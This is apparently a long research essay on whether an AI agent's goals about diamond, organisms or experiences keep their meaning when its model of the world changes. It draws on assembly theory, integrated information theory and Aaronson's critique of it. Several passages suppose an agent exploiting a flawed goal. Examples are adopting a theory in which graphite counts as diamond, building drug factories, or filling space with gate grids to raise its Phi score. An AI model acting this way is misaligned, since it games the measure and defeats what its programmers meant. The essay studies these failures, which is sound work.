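A slightly wrong translation of the goal may be more dangerous than one that fails completely. In a table that Pärnpuu reproduces, Stuart Armstrong ranks the ways an agent's utility function could go wrong. He sees no danger if the agent can no longer understand the world. He rates the danger as very high if the utility function is completely scrambled but the agent can still act on it, although people may notice the change. He thinks the worst case is the old utility function with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect it.

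### Steps and slopes

Colthurst (2013) objects that composing the old utility function with a map may not give the agent what it really wants. Suppose an agent knows of ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its number. It then discovers a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If the map sends each new position to the old one that contains it, new positions 0 to 9 are all worth 0 and new positions 10 to 19 are all worth 1, so the agent would have no reason to move from 10 to 19. Colthurst thinks it would probably prefer a utility that rises steadily along the line.

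A commenter replies that de Blanc's maps give probabilities, which can smooth out the steps. In the corridor, if the four old places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new ones are worth about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The middle place falls halfway between its neighbours, but moving to or from an end still changes the utility twice as much as moving to or from the middle.

The old goal doesn't determine whether the steps should be equal, because it didn't refer to five places. Colthurst suggests giving the agent "meta-preferences" among possible new utility functions, such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. He admits that mathematics can't supply all of them. Suppose programmers make a robot risk-averse about one resource, and it later discovers another. There is no predetermined right answer about how cautious it should be with the new one, but it will need some attitude towards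 it.

Colthurst also doubts that agents would often have to construct the map themselves, because the evidence that convinces a scientist to adopt a new theory usually suggests how the new theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities and working out how acceleration changes them. Physicists who discovered the nucleus learned at the same time what carbon atoms consist of.

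This makes goals about diamond look fairly safe, but basic physical quantities can need rebinding too. In Newton's mechanics, a one-kilogram weight at rest has no kinetic energy, and it has no energy just from having mass. In Einstein's, its mass alone amounts to about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules. An agent programmed in 1900 to maximise energy would have had to decide whether this energy counted. So Tegmark's guarantee that such goals stay well defined is too strong.

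Some higher-level terms have survived changes in the physics used to explain them. Quantum mechanics implies that atoms keep some of their motion even at absolute zero, so their mean kinetic energy no longer gives the right temperature there. But the definition of temperature in terms of entropy and energy works in both classical and quantum mechanics. This is some evidence for stating goals in higher-level terms, though physicists had to work out that definition first. Nobody has a comparable definition of pain, and a new theory of particles is unlikely to provide one.

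### Finding diamond in a new model

Arbital discusses several ways for an agent to find diamond again after its model changes. One is to restrict its hypotheses to a human-readable language that can still describe any computable world. For example, every hypothesis could be a dynamic Bayesian network, which records how variables affect one another over time. A utility function can refer to the cause of a picture in such a network, whereas an arbitrary program may have no part that is identifiable as a cause. In a richer language, the model that best explained the evidence might already have a category for diamond, much as Wentworth and Lorell hope that different agents will share natural latents. But the best network might represent the world only by simulating another program that simulates the world, which would leave the programmers no better off than with the giant atomic computer.

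Another approach is to search each new model for something that fits a description. Carbon could be described as a thing made of six parts of one type, six of a second and six of a third, which bonds to four things like itself in a tetrahedron. The three types are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description doesn't name them, so the agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes. The search could fail if the new theory didn't divide matter into parts that the agent could count.

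The agent could also identify diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But a picture has many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the stone, and the pressure that formed the stone underground. More varied examples might rule out some of these causes.

A stranger problem is called "Christiano's hack". Suppose a distant superintelligence simulates many AIs that receive the same sense data as this one. If the AI can't tell whether it is one of them, it may conclude that the superintelligence's computer is the most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds. The superintelligence could then influence what the AI takes "diamond" to mean.

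If a search finds several candidates for diamond, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, instead of pursuing a mixture. But if the agent has defined its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it will have the same problem identifying them as it had with diamond.

### Whether anyone would hard-code a model

A commenter on the Arbital article thinks this last problem wouldn't arise in any serious proposal. An AI that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method to work it out again under a new theory. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics and would help it decide which physics to accept, so a theory that implied there were no programmers would look wrong to it.

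Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to write down a model of the world by hand and say what diamond is in that model. Everyone agrees that this is a dead end for realistic goals. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought the diamond story was a strange way to describe it.

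The article gives a partial answer. A realistic agent wouldn't model everything in terms of atoms. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. If its goal referred to a particular part of the old representation, the goal would then refer to nothing, or to whatever the agent stored there next. So the problem doesn't depend on anyone hard-coding a theory of physics.

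The rebinding problem does depend on the goal referring to a particular representation, and the commenter's AI would instead learn what words refer to from what it perceives. But it could still learn the wrong concept, because the examples might fit "what people would believe is a diamond" as well as "diamond", as with Christiano and colleagues' reporter. The commenter seems right that new physics is a small part of the difficulty, but learning from perception replaces the rebinding problem with the problem of learning the right concept.

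### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even an agent that had learned the right concept would sometimes have to extend it. When physicists discovered neutrons, "carbon" could have come to mean nuclei with six protons, or only those with six protons and six neutrons. Both definitions include a typical carbon atom, but the second excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

The stricter definition would also exclude carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. An atom in a diamond would count only if it and its four neighbours all had six neutrons, as is the case for about 95% of atoms. A diamond maximiser with this definition would therefore have a reason to sort isotopes, which its programmers had never considered.

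Nothing in nuclear physics makes one of these definitions correct, and it hardly matters to people which one the agent uses. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a great deal. We could know everything about chimpanzees' brains and abilities and still disagree about how much they matter, so anyone who redefined "person" in those terms would be taking a side in that disagreement.

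The same thing can happen when one kind turns out to be two. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of people who valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as a single thing called warmth. After learning that the two have different physical causes, they could go on valuing both, or decide that they had only ever cared about one of them.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* concludes from cases like these that people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and that how they do so depends on their values. On this view, an AI that had learned people's present concepts perfectly, but only from objective questions, still couldn't predict how people would extend those concepts.

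One response is for the agent to notice when a question goes beyond its examples. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a set of examples in which every paragliding pilot has either both a licence and experience or neither. An AI could notice that the two always occur together and decline to judge a pilot who has only one. Similarly, an agent could make diamonds from ordinary carbon and ask people about carbon-14. But, as with the mirror-image dog, it could not tell when to ask without already knowing which differences matter to people.

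### A test that could decide it

The list of research problems on Arbital includes a small experiment that could provide evidence on this question. An agent learns a causal network from its sensor readings, and its goal concerns something at least two causal steps back from those readings. A program finds this thing in the learned network, and the agent pursues it. New evidence then forces the agent to change the network, and the experimenters check whether the agent still pursues the same thing. In a harder version, several parts of the new network could match the old goal.

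For a fair test, the experimenters would have to write the identifying program before seeing the second network, because almost anyone can match two models by hand once both are available. The agent also mustn't benefit from influencing the match. If a diamond maximiser could score more by adopting a theory in which graphite counted as diamond, it would have a reason to look for evidence for that theory. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its choices can't change.

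Repeated success with many different networks would be good evidence that goals can survive a change of theory. The sealed lamp would count against any method that relies only on structure, and a similar failure in a more realistic world would be more serious. Experimenters can judge success at making diamond by looking at what the agent makes, but to judge success at reducing pain, they would already have to know which states in the new model are painful.

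## Whether organisms have a physical signature

It should be easier to check whether an agent has preserved organisms than whether it has reduced pain, because people can see and count organisms. Tegmark included the fraction of matter in the form of humans or *E. coli* among the goals that look definable, but humans and *E. coli* are two of the easiest organisms to count.

### One organism or many?

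A Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a siphonophore, a colony of small animals that all bud from one fertilised egg. Some catch prey, some digest it and some reproduce. It counts as one organism by its genes or by its outer boundary. Zoologists call it a colony because each member is built like a whole polyp or jellyfish of a related species, so their reason depends on ancestry.

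Pando, a stand of aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks growing from one root system, all with essentially the same genes. It is one organism if we count by genes and 47,000 if we count by trunks. An agent whose goal counted distinct genomes could cut down all but one trunk without lowering its score, and it would count identical twins as one person. A lichen, by contrast, has one body but at least two genomes.

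A definition based on cells excludes viruses, which are not made of cells but reproduce and evolve inside the cells they infect. It is also too broad, since every cell in a human body would count as an organism.

Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, finds at least fifteen rival definitions of an organism and argues that choosing the wrong one leads to wrong predictions. Female aphids clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually once, at the end of the season. If an organism is whatever grows from a fertilised egg, all the insects cloned from one egg's descendants are parts of a single aphid. If it is whatever grows from a single cell, each insect is an organism. Suppose every insect in such a group starts the summer with the same version of a gene, and by autumn a fitter mutant version has spread to 80% of them. A biologist who treated the group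 as one individual would wrongly expect its offspring to carry mostly the old version.

### Organisms defined by natural selection

Clarke's solution resembles Putnam's account of pain. She defines an organism by what certain mechanisms do, whatever they consist of. Policing mechanisms limit natural selection among an organism's parts. For example, when an animal develops from a single cell, its cells have nearly identical genes, so selection among them has little to act on. Demarcation mechanisms make selection between whole organisms possible. Sexual reproduction does this by making offspring differ. *Botryllus*, a marine animal that spreads over rocks, does it by growing a barrier of scar tissue against some of its neighbours instead of fusing with them.

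An organism needs both kinds of mechanism. A human muscle cell has many policing mechanisms, but the body has suppressed its ability to compete with other cells, so it isn't an organism. Earth's biosphere probably isn't one either, because it doesn't belong to a population of biospheres.

On this account, being an organism is a matter of degree. Clarke imagines a mutation that makes some free-living cells slightly sticky. These cells form clumps, selection begins to act weakly between clumps, and it may then favour mechanisms that hold the clumps together. Pando and its trunks could likewise all be organisms to some degree, if mutations in one trunk pass to the shoots that grow from it.

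If Clarke is right, a function $f$ that identifies organisms must take each object's surroundings into account. She treats most cancers as evolutionary dead ends because they die with the patient, but makes an exception for the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils pass to one another. Two tumour cells could therefore be identical atom for atom but differ in whether they count as organisms, because only one lives among devils that can spread it.

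The complete microstate includes the surroundings, so $f$ could still use them. It would have to find other objects of the same type, predict how they would reproduce, and work out how closely their offspring would resemble them. Clarke suggests comparing the strength of selection at different levels using Price's equation:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

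Here $z$ is a trait, such as height, and $w$ is an individual's number of offspring. The first term is the change in average height because taller individuals have more offspring. The second is the change because offspring differ from their parents. The equation applies only once the world has been divided into individuals, so $f$ would have to try many divisions and compare the results. A computer could do this in principle, but the procedure would be far more complicated than the short formula for temperature.

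Clarke's definition might also pick out the wrong things for a goal. A sterile mule can't pass on any of its traits, so on a strict reading it can't take part in natural selection. Someone who wants animals to thrive presumably wants mules to thrive too. Clarke designed her definition to help biologists explain evolution, not to decide what to protect.

She also separates the "levels problem" (whether the organism is the cell, the insect or the colony) from the "life problem" (whether anything present is alive). Her account deals mainly with the levels problem. Researchers have proposed measures that start from lower-level data for both problems.

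### Predicting a system from its own past

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a way to find individuals that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what life there was made of. The visitors would measure many quantities over time, divide them provisionally into a system $S$ and its environment $E$, and calculate

$$A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n), \qquad nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$$

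Here $I$ is the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. Autonomy, $A^*$, measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Non-closure, $nC$, measures how much the environment adds to that prediction. An individual should have high autonomy and low non-closure.

Take a system and an environment that can each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other:

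| Rule for the system's next state | $A^*$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its present state | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the environment | 0 | 1 |
| Become 1 if system and environment differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, neither the system nor the environment alone predicts the system's next state, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues have another measure that detects this, $A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n)$. It is 1 bit here and 0 when the system just copies its environment.

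The approach suits some of the hard cases, because individuality comes in degrees and individuals can contain others, so an ant and its colony could both count. But a stone keeps its present state better than a sheep does, so it could score perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues say that living individuals also need mechanisms for correcting errors, but their formulas don't test for these. Someone also has to choose the variables and the time scale, and the regularities may disappear if the steps are too short or too long.

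Krakauer and colleagues look for an individual's boundary by adding variables to the system and checking whether autonomy rises. Adding variables never lowers autonomy, and it can raise it even when the variables are unrelated. For example, two stones at opposite ends of a field can have 2 bits of autonomy where one has 1, although they have nothing to do with each other. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also check whether non-closure falls, which excludes the second stone because it never influenced the first.

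Exact copies cause a different difficulty because they have the same content. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that no informational property of that content can distinguish them. It developed a solution for patterns in cellular automata, which measures how much information two candidate individuals share when someone intervenes on the system. A goal about sheep would need a test like this to count two identical clones as two sheep.

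### Counting the steps to build a molecule

Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker helped to develop, starts from the idea that living things make many copies of molecules too complicated to arise by chance. A molecule's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from chemical bonds, if any piece already made can be reused.

Cyclopentane has five carbon atoms in a ring, joined by five bonds. (The index ignores hydrogen.) We can build it like this:

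1. Join two carbon–carbon bonds to make a chain of two bonds.
2. Join two of these chains to make a chain of four.
3. Add one more bond to close the ring.

Its index is 3. No shorter route exists because each step can at most double the number of bonds, so two steps give at most four. Repetitive molecules have a low index for their size. Benzo[j]fluoranthene, which chemists have found in a meteorite, has 20 carbon atoms but an index of only 6. Taxol, a cancer drug found in the bark of the Pacific yew, has an index of 23.

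Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, modelled chemistry as a random process and estimated that a molecule with an assembly index between 15 and 20 would have about a 1 in $10^{23}$ chance of forming. They also broke up molecules in a mass spectrometry experiment and found a correlation of 0.89 between the number of different fragments and the index. Their samples included *E. coli*, yeast, beer, granite and a meteorite, and the analysts didn't know where some of them came from. Only material from living things scored above about 15. Some Scotch whisky scored below that, so a low score doesn't rule out a living origin.

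Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, give a formula for the highest index that should be detectable without life:

$$a_M = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(N_T/M)}{\ln(1+b)} \right\rfloor - 1$$

$N_T$ is the number of molecules in the sample, $M$ is the number of copies an instrument needs to detect one type, and $b$ is the number of new structures that each step makes possible. The brackets mean rounding down. With $N_T = 10^{20}$, $M = 10{,}000$ and $b = 12$, the limit is 13. But Cronin and Walker chose $b$ to fit the highest index measured in lifeless samples, so the limit's agreement with that measurement is no evidence for the formula. They extrapolate to a limit of about 71 for a lifeless system with as many molecules as the observable universe has atoms.

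The formula assumes that lifeless chemistry follows every branch equally. Real reactions often favour a few products, which could form in large numbers even if making them takes many steps.

### The dispute over minerals

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for such products among the clusters of charged atoms that make up some minerals. They calculated an index of 20 for a cluster in ewingite and 21 for one in ilmajokite, using the counting method behind the original threshold. A more exact method gave 18 for both. Ewingite is a doubtful counterexample, because it forms where oxygen has altered other minerals, and photosynthesis supplies most of Earth's oxygen. Ilmajokite, however, forms in igneous rock without any help from life.

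Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied in *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required to Determine The Threshold* that the threshold of 15 was an experimental result for molecules with covalent bonds. The theory predicts that a threshold exists, but its value can differ for other building blocks. They also objected that Hazen and colleagues had only calculated assembly indices, for clusters too unstable to measure.

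This reply defends the original result but makes it less useful for defining a goal. If every kind of chemistry has its own threshold, someone has to find each one by testing samples already known to be lifeless, so an agent couldn't just apply "above 15" to unfamiliar matter. Cronin himself told Scientific American that the threshold could be different on other worlds.

Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024), in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, argue that the assembly index does no better than standard methods of data compression. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity*, reply that the index is mathematically different from those methods and that the theory also considers the number of copies. Those differences don't establish that the theory detects life any better than compression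 methods do.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Quantifying the Complexity of Materials with Assembly Theory* (2025) calls it an open question whether minerals have a threshold. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) ties the value of 15 to the water-based organic chemistry that researchers have studied. But *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) still presents the index as universal and doesn't cite Hazen's work on minerals. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism*, also from August 2026, argues that a complex molecule is little evidence of life unless we know its geological setting.

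The threshold has held so far for organic molecules. According to *Assembly Spaces* (2026), every molecule in the tested samples that had an index above 15 and more than 10,000 copies came from life.

### A sign of life is not an organism

A probe looking for life on another planet needs only evidence that living things have existed there. Marshall and colleagues' method detected biological molecules in material about 14 million years old. Detecting such remains is useful for a probe, but a goal of preserving organisms has to distinguish living ones from their remains. A minute after a sheep dies, nearly all its molecules are the same, so their assembly indices have hardly changed.

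Cronin and Walker describe objects above the threshold as "either alive or the product of life", a category that includes a bottle of Taxol. Rutter and colleagues found that some synthetic drugs have a higher index than any natural product in their database with the same number of bonds. An agent that maximised the index would have reason to build drug factories instead of planting forests.

Programmers could combine the two approaches and require both that a system's present state predict its future and that the system make complex molecules in quantity. This would exclude the stone and the bottle of Taxol, but it might not exclude an automated drug factory, which has a stable organisation and mass-produces complex molecules.

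The best test would use life that originated separately from ours, either on another planet or from non-living ingredients in a chemist's lab. Researchers would have to specify their proposed physical condition for being an organism beforehand, then apply it to the new life and to controls such as ilmajokite, a fresh corpse and an automated factory. If it sorted them all correctly, "organism" would look much more like temperature, a kind with many realizers and one principle behind them. If a lifeless reaction produced plenty of a covalent molecule with an assembly index of 20, that would refute the proposed sign of life, but some other condition might still work.

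The test would also fail if people who agreed on all the facts still disagreed about the right answers. A biologist predicting evolution and a farmer caring for mules may need different conditions for counting something as an organism. The programmers would then have to decide what they wanted to protect before anyone could look for its physical signature.

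## Whether experiences have a physical signature

We can see another creature but not its experiences, so a function $f$ that detected experiences would have to rely on some physical sign.

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is the most developed attempt to calculate whether a physical system has experiences and how much. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list features they believe every possible experience has, then look for a physical property to match each one. One of these features is that an experience is a unified whole. For example, someone looking at a white wall doesn't see its left and right halves separately. A system has the matching physical property if its parts affect one another so much that we can't treat it as two systems without losing something.

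### Two units and a cut

Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each of which can be 0 or 1. At every step, each unit copies the other's previous state. *PyPhi* (2017), which describes software for IIT's calculations, explains how to make a transition table for such a system by putting it into each possible state and recording what happens next.

| A, B now | A, B next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
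| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the system is now in state 1, 0. The next state is certain to be 0, 1. If all four present states were equally likely, the probability of that result would be only 1/4. IIT measures the difference that the present state makes as

$$ii = p(\text{next}\mid\text{now})\,\log_2\frac{p(\text{next}\mid\text{now})}{p(\text{next})}$$

which is $1 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If each unit copied the other correctly only 90% of the time, it would be about 1.37 bits.

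Now we cut the system in two by replacing each unit's influence on the other with a coin toss. The probability of 0, 1 falls to 1/4, so the cut destroys both bits. If each unit kept its own state instead, the present state would still provide 2 bits about the next one, but the cut would destroy nothing. According to IIT, the units that copy each other form one system, while the units that keep their own states form two.

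A system's integrated information, written $\varphi_s$, is how much it loses under the cut that does the least damage. If we add a third unit, C, that keeps its own state, we can separate it from A and B without losing anything. The three units together therefore have no integrated information, although A and B together still do. The full method also includes cuts that block influence in only one direction, and it covers the system's possible past states as well as its future ones.

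When sets of units overlap, only the set with the highest $\varphi_s$ counts as conscious. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues with three noisy units, one pair scores 0.17, all three together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.06 alone. The pair therefore counts as conscious, and the third unit is part of its surroundings. A further calculation adds up how the groups of units within the conscious set affect one another. The total, $\Phi$, is the amount of experience.

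This competition means that $f$ must take a system's surroundings into account, as it must for Clarke's tumour cells. If two brains were identical atom for atom, but one belonged to a larger system with a higher $\varphi_s$, only the other would be conscious in its own right.

### Why nobody has calculated it for a brain

A system of $n$ units can be divided into two groups in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, which is 3 for three units and about $6.3 \times 10^{29}$ for a hundred. For the 16 billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex, the number has about 4.8 billion digits. IIT also requires considering divisions into more than two groups.

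*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that $\Phi$ isn't well defined for real physical systems, so a faster computer would not be enough to calculate it. IIT requires us to try every way of dividing matter into units and time into steps, and to keep the one that gives the highest score. But its formulas need the probability of the next state given only the present one, and many divisions leave out information needed to determine that probability. For example, if we record only a ball's position, we can't predict where it will be next without knowing where it was before. In such cases the formulas give no unique answer, and the usual ways of modelling brains have the same problem.

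The formulas also start by assuming that all of a unit's states are equally likely. That assumption is impossible for a quantity such as a neuron's voltage, which varies continuously and has no precise limits. The most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields, so Barrett and colleagues think IIT would need reformulating to fit them.

Tegmark listed the amount of consciousness among his physically definable goals, but so far IIT defines it only for small networks of idealised switches.

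In people, researchers instead stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and doctors use the method to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call this measure a proxy for $\Phi$, much as a country's GDP is a proxy for its standard of living. Nobody can put a limit on how far it might be from the true value, so it isn't an approximation. When researchers tested several other proxies on simple models, the proxies often moved in different directions.

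### The conscious grid

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that very simple systems could have more integrated information ($\Phi$) than a human brain. He used an older version of $\Phi$, and his main example was a calculation like those in the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs. Every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, so cutting the system in two anywhere loses a great deal of information. He estimated that with about $10^{14}$ variables, the system's $\Phi$ would exceed any plausible limit for the brain. A circuit could achieve a similar effect with each logic gate connected to as few as three others, if the gates were wired as an "expander", a network in which every group of gates connects to many others.

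Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted this conclusion and replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. A straight cut through the middle of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid breaks 1,000 connections, while a cut through a line of a million gates breaks only one. The grid's $\Phi$ therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, while a line of any length has almost none.

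Tononi argued that facts about the brain are a better test of a theory than common sense. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's basic modules lack sideways connections to one another.

Aaronson replies that the cerebellum might have experiences that the rest of the brain has no access to. Tononi rules this out only because it seems implausible. If implausibility is reason enough to count the cerebellum as a success for IIT, it is also reason enough to count the grid as a failure. Aaronson compares the theory to a new thermometer that gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice. We would throw the thermometer away, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. The modern definition of temperature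 got the clear cases right, which is one reason to trust it in strange ones.

This reply doesn't prove that the grid has no experiences, but it does undermine the main evidence for trusting the theory about grids.

Barrett and colleagues have a different defence. A grid whose gates are all off never changes, and according to IIT it would experience only empty space, however large the grid. They suggest describing consciousness with several numbers, including one for how much its contents vary over time. The idle grid's only high score would be its average $\Phi$.

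An agent told to maximise $\Phi$ would still have a reason to build such networks, and it would have no need for animals. With a million gates, it could get a $\Phi$ of about 1,000 from a grid and perhaps half a million from an expander. If its goal was the total $\Phi$ of all conscious systems, it could improve on the single grid by splitting it into a hundred grids of 10,000 gates, which would score about 100 each, or 10,000 altogether. *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm* (2022) already describes a program that searches for small networks with a high $\Phi$ and finds better ones than simpler searches do.

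A goal of reducing pain would need more than $\Phi$, which measures the amount of experience whether it is pleasant or not. According to IIT, the pattern of influences within a system determines what its experience is like. Supporters have used this idea to explain why space looks extended and why time seems to flow, but Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering.

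### The 2025 test

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of IIT and of a rival theory, global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain widely broadcasts information about it, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. IIT's supporters think consciousness probably resides mainly towards the back of the cortex. The two sides agreed in advance on predictions and what would count as failure, and neutral teams did the research. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

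The 256 participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each image appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with MEG, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

IIT's supporters predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last for as long as a picture was shown, and that areas there would stay synchronised throughout. The workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared, along with brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas.

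| What the researchers looked for | Back of the brain (IIT) | Prefrontal cortex (workspace theory) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about what the person saw | Present, including which way a face pointed | Present for faces versus objects, but mostly absent for which way a face pointed |
| The predicted timing of activity | Found at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about which way a face pointed soon faded | Found at none of 655 electrodes in the main analysis |
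| The predicted synchrony | Brief, not lasting | Absent on the planned measure, present on an exploratory one |

The lack of lasting synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT, though it may partly reflect a lack of data, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas. The workspace theory was challenged most directly by the missing burst when pictures disappeared. That result is harder to attribute to the electrodes, because those in prefrontal cortex detected strong responses when the same pictures appeared. The consortium didn't declare either theory the winner.

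The experiment tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain, not $\Phi$, because Ferrante and colleagues considered the mathematical core of either theory difficult to test directly. Supporters of IIT could change those claims and keep the formula for $\Phi$. The formula matters more for a goal written over microstates, because claims about the cortex can't be applied to an octopus, which doesn't have one.

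The theory is also scientifically disputed, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities everywhere, from "weak" IIT, which looks for related measures in particular experiments. They think the evidence so far fits both. An agent could use weak IIT to monitor a patient under anaesthesia, but not to judge whether grids or robots have experiences.

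Better measurements may help. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson of the 2025 test is about the measurements rather than the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies could supply the single-neuron recordings that the human study lacked.

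### A pattern of processing

Functionalists think that the right pattern of processing is enough for experience, regardless of what carries it out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, on this view, the relevant software could even run on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. IIT implies that the pattern is not enough. Tononi and Koch (2014) write in *Consciousness* that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain, because under IIT, experience depends on the computer's physical causes and effects.

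A well-known argument for functionalism imagines surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the cells did, so the person's behavior never changes. It seems unlikely that replacing one cell would make a difference to their experience, or that the experience could gradually disappear while they went on describing it as usual. The finished silicon brain should therefore be conscious too.

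The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice.

To use this view in a goal, the programmers would have to specify the pattern and rule out mappings under which even a rock would count as having the pattern.

### Living tissue

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth doubts that surgeons could replace brain cells with silicon parts at all. Brain cells signal with nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which means their signalling isn't separate from keeping the cell alive.

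Seth thinks only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and he argues that a simulated brain would be guaranteed to have experiences only if computation is enough to produce them. Living things, such as cells, constantly rebuild their own parts and boundaries, whereas a car factory makes cars but not itself. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, so an artificial system that maintained itself in this way might qualify.

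He also questions whether $f$ can ignore the small details of a brain. Engineers design computers so that programmers don't have to think about the physics of the chips. Evolution doesn't guarantee a similar separation in brains, so the small details may affect what happens on a larger scale.

To put Seth's view into a goal, the programmers would need a physical condition for being alive, which is itself hard to specify, and a second one that picks out the living things that have experiences. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If those properties are what matter, $f$ could test for them and ignore whether the system is alive.

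The three views agree about people who are awake, but not about some of the things a capable agent could build:

| System | IIT | Functionalism | Seth's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large idle grid of gates | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Accurate brain simulation on an ordinary computer | Almost no experience | Conscious | Probably not conscious |
| Artificial living cells arranged like a brain | Conscious if integrated enough | Conscious if the processing matches | Possibly conscious |

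The programmers could hedge between theories instead of choosing one. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) does this by treating rival theories as separate "stances". But an agent that averaged the amounts of experience predicted by each theory could end up following IIT almost entirely. A grid's $\Phi$ has no upper limit, so a large enough grid would dominate the average even if the programmers gave IIT a weight of only 1%.

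### If there is no exact fact

Seth assumes that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, regardless of what people agree to say about it. Some philosophers doubt this. Illusionists think introspection misleads us because our brains represent experiences as having special private qualities that nothing actually has. Dennett similarly held that the question of why experience accompanies physical processes, which Chalmers named the "hard problem", needs to be dissolved instead of solved. Aaronson considers this position consistent, as long as its supporters don't also claim that their favourite theory solves the hard problem.

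Illusionism alone doesn't rule out an exact fact, since there could still be one about which brains produce the illusion. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and machines, goes further, arguing that calling a physical process conscious is partly a matter of interpretation.

If Tomasik is right, there are many acceptable versions of $f$. They would all count the pain of a burnt hand, but they could differ about an insect or a robot. An agent couldn't choose between them by learning more neuroscience, so the programmers would have to decide which processes they cared about, much as they would have to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. Aaronson's argument about the grid would also become stronger, because there would be no hidden fact that we could get wrong by relying on common sense.

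### What evidence could decide

Aaronson (2019) points out in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that researchers have no independent "consciousness-meter" for checking a theory's predictions. They mostly depend on what people report, and some theories disagree in ways that would not affect any report.

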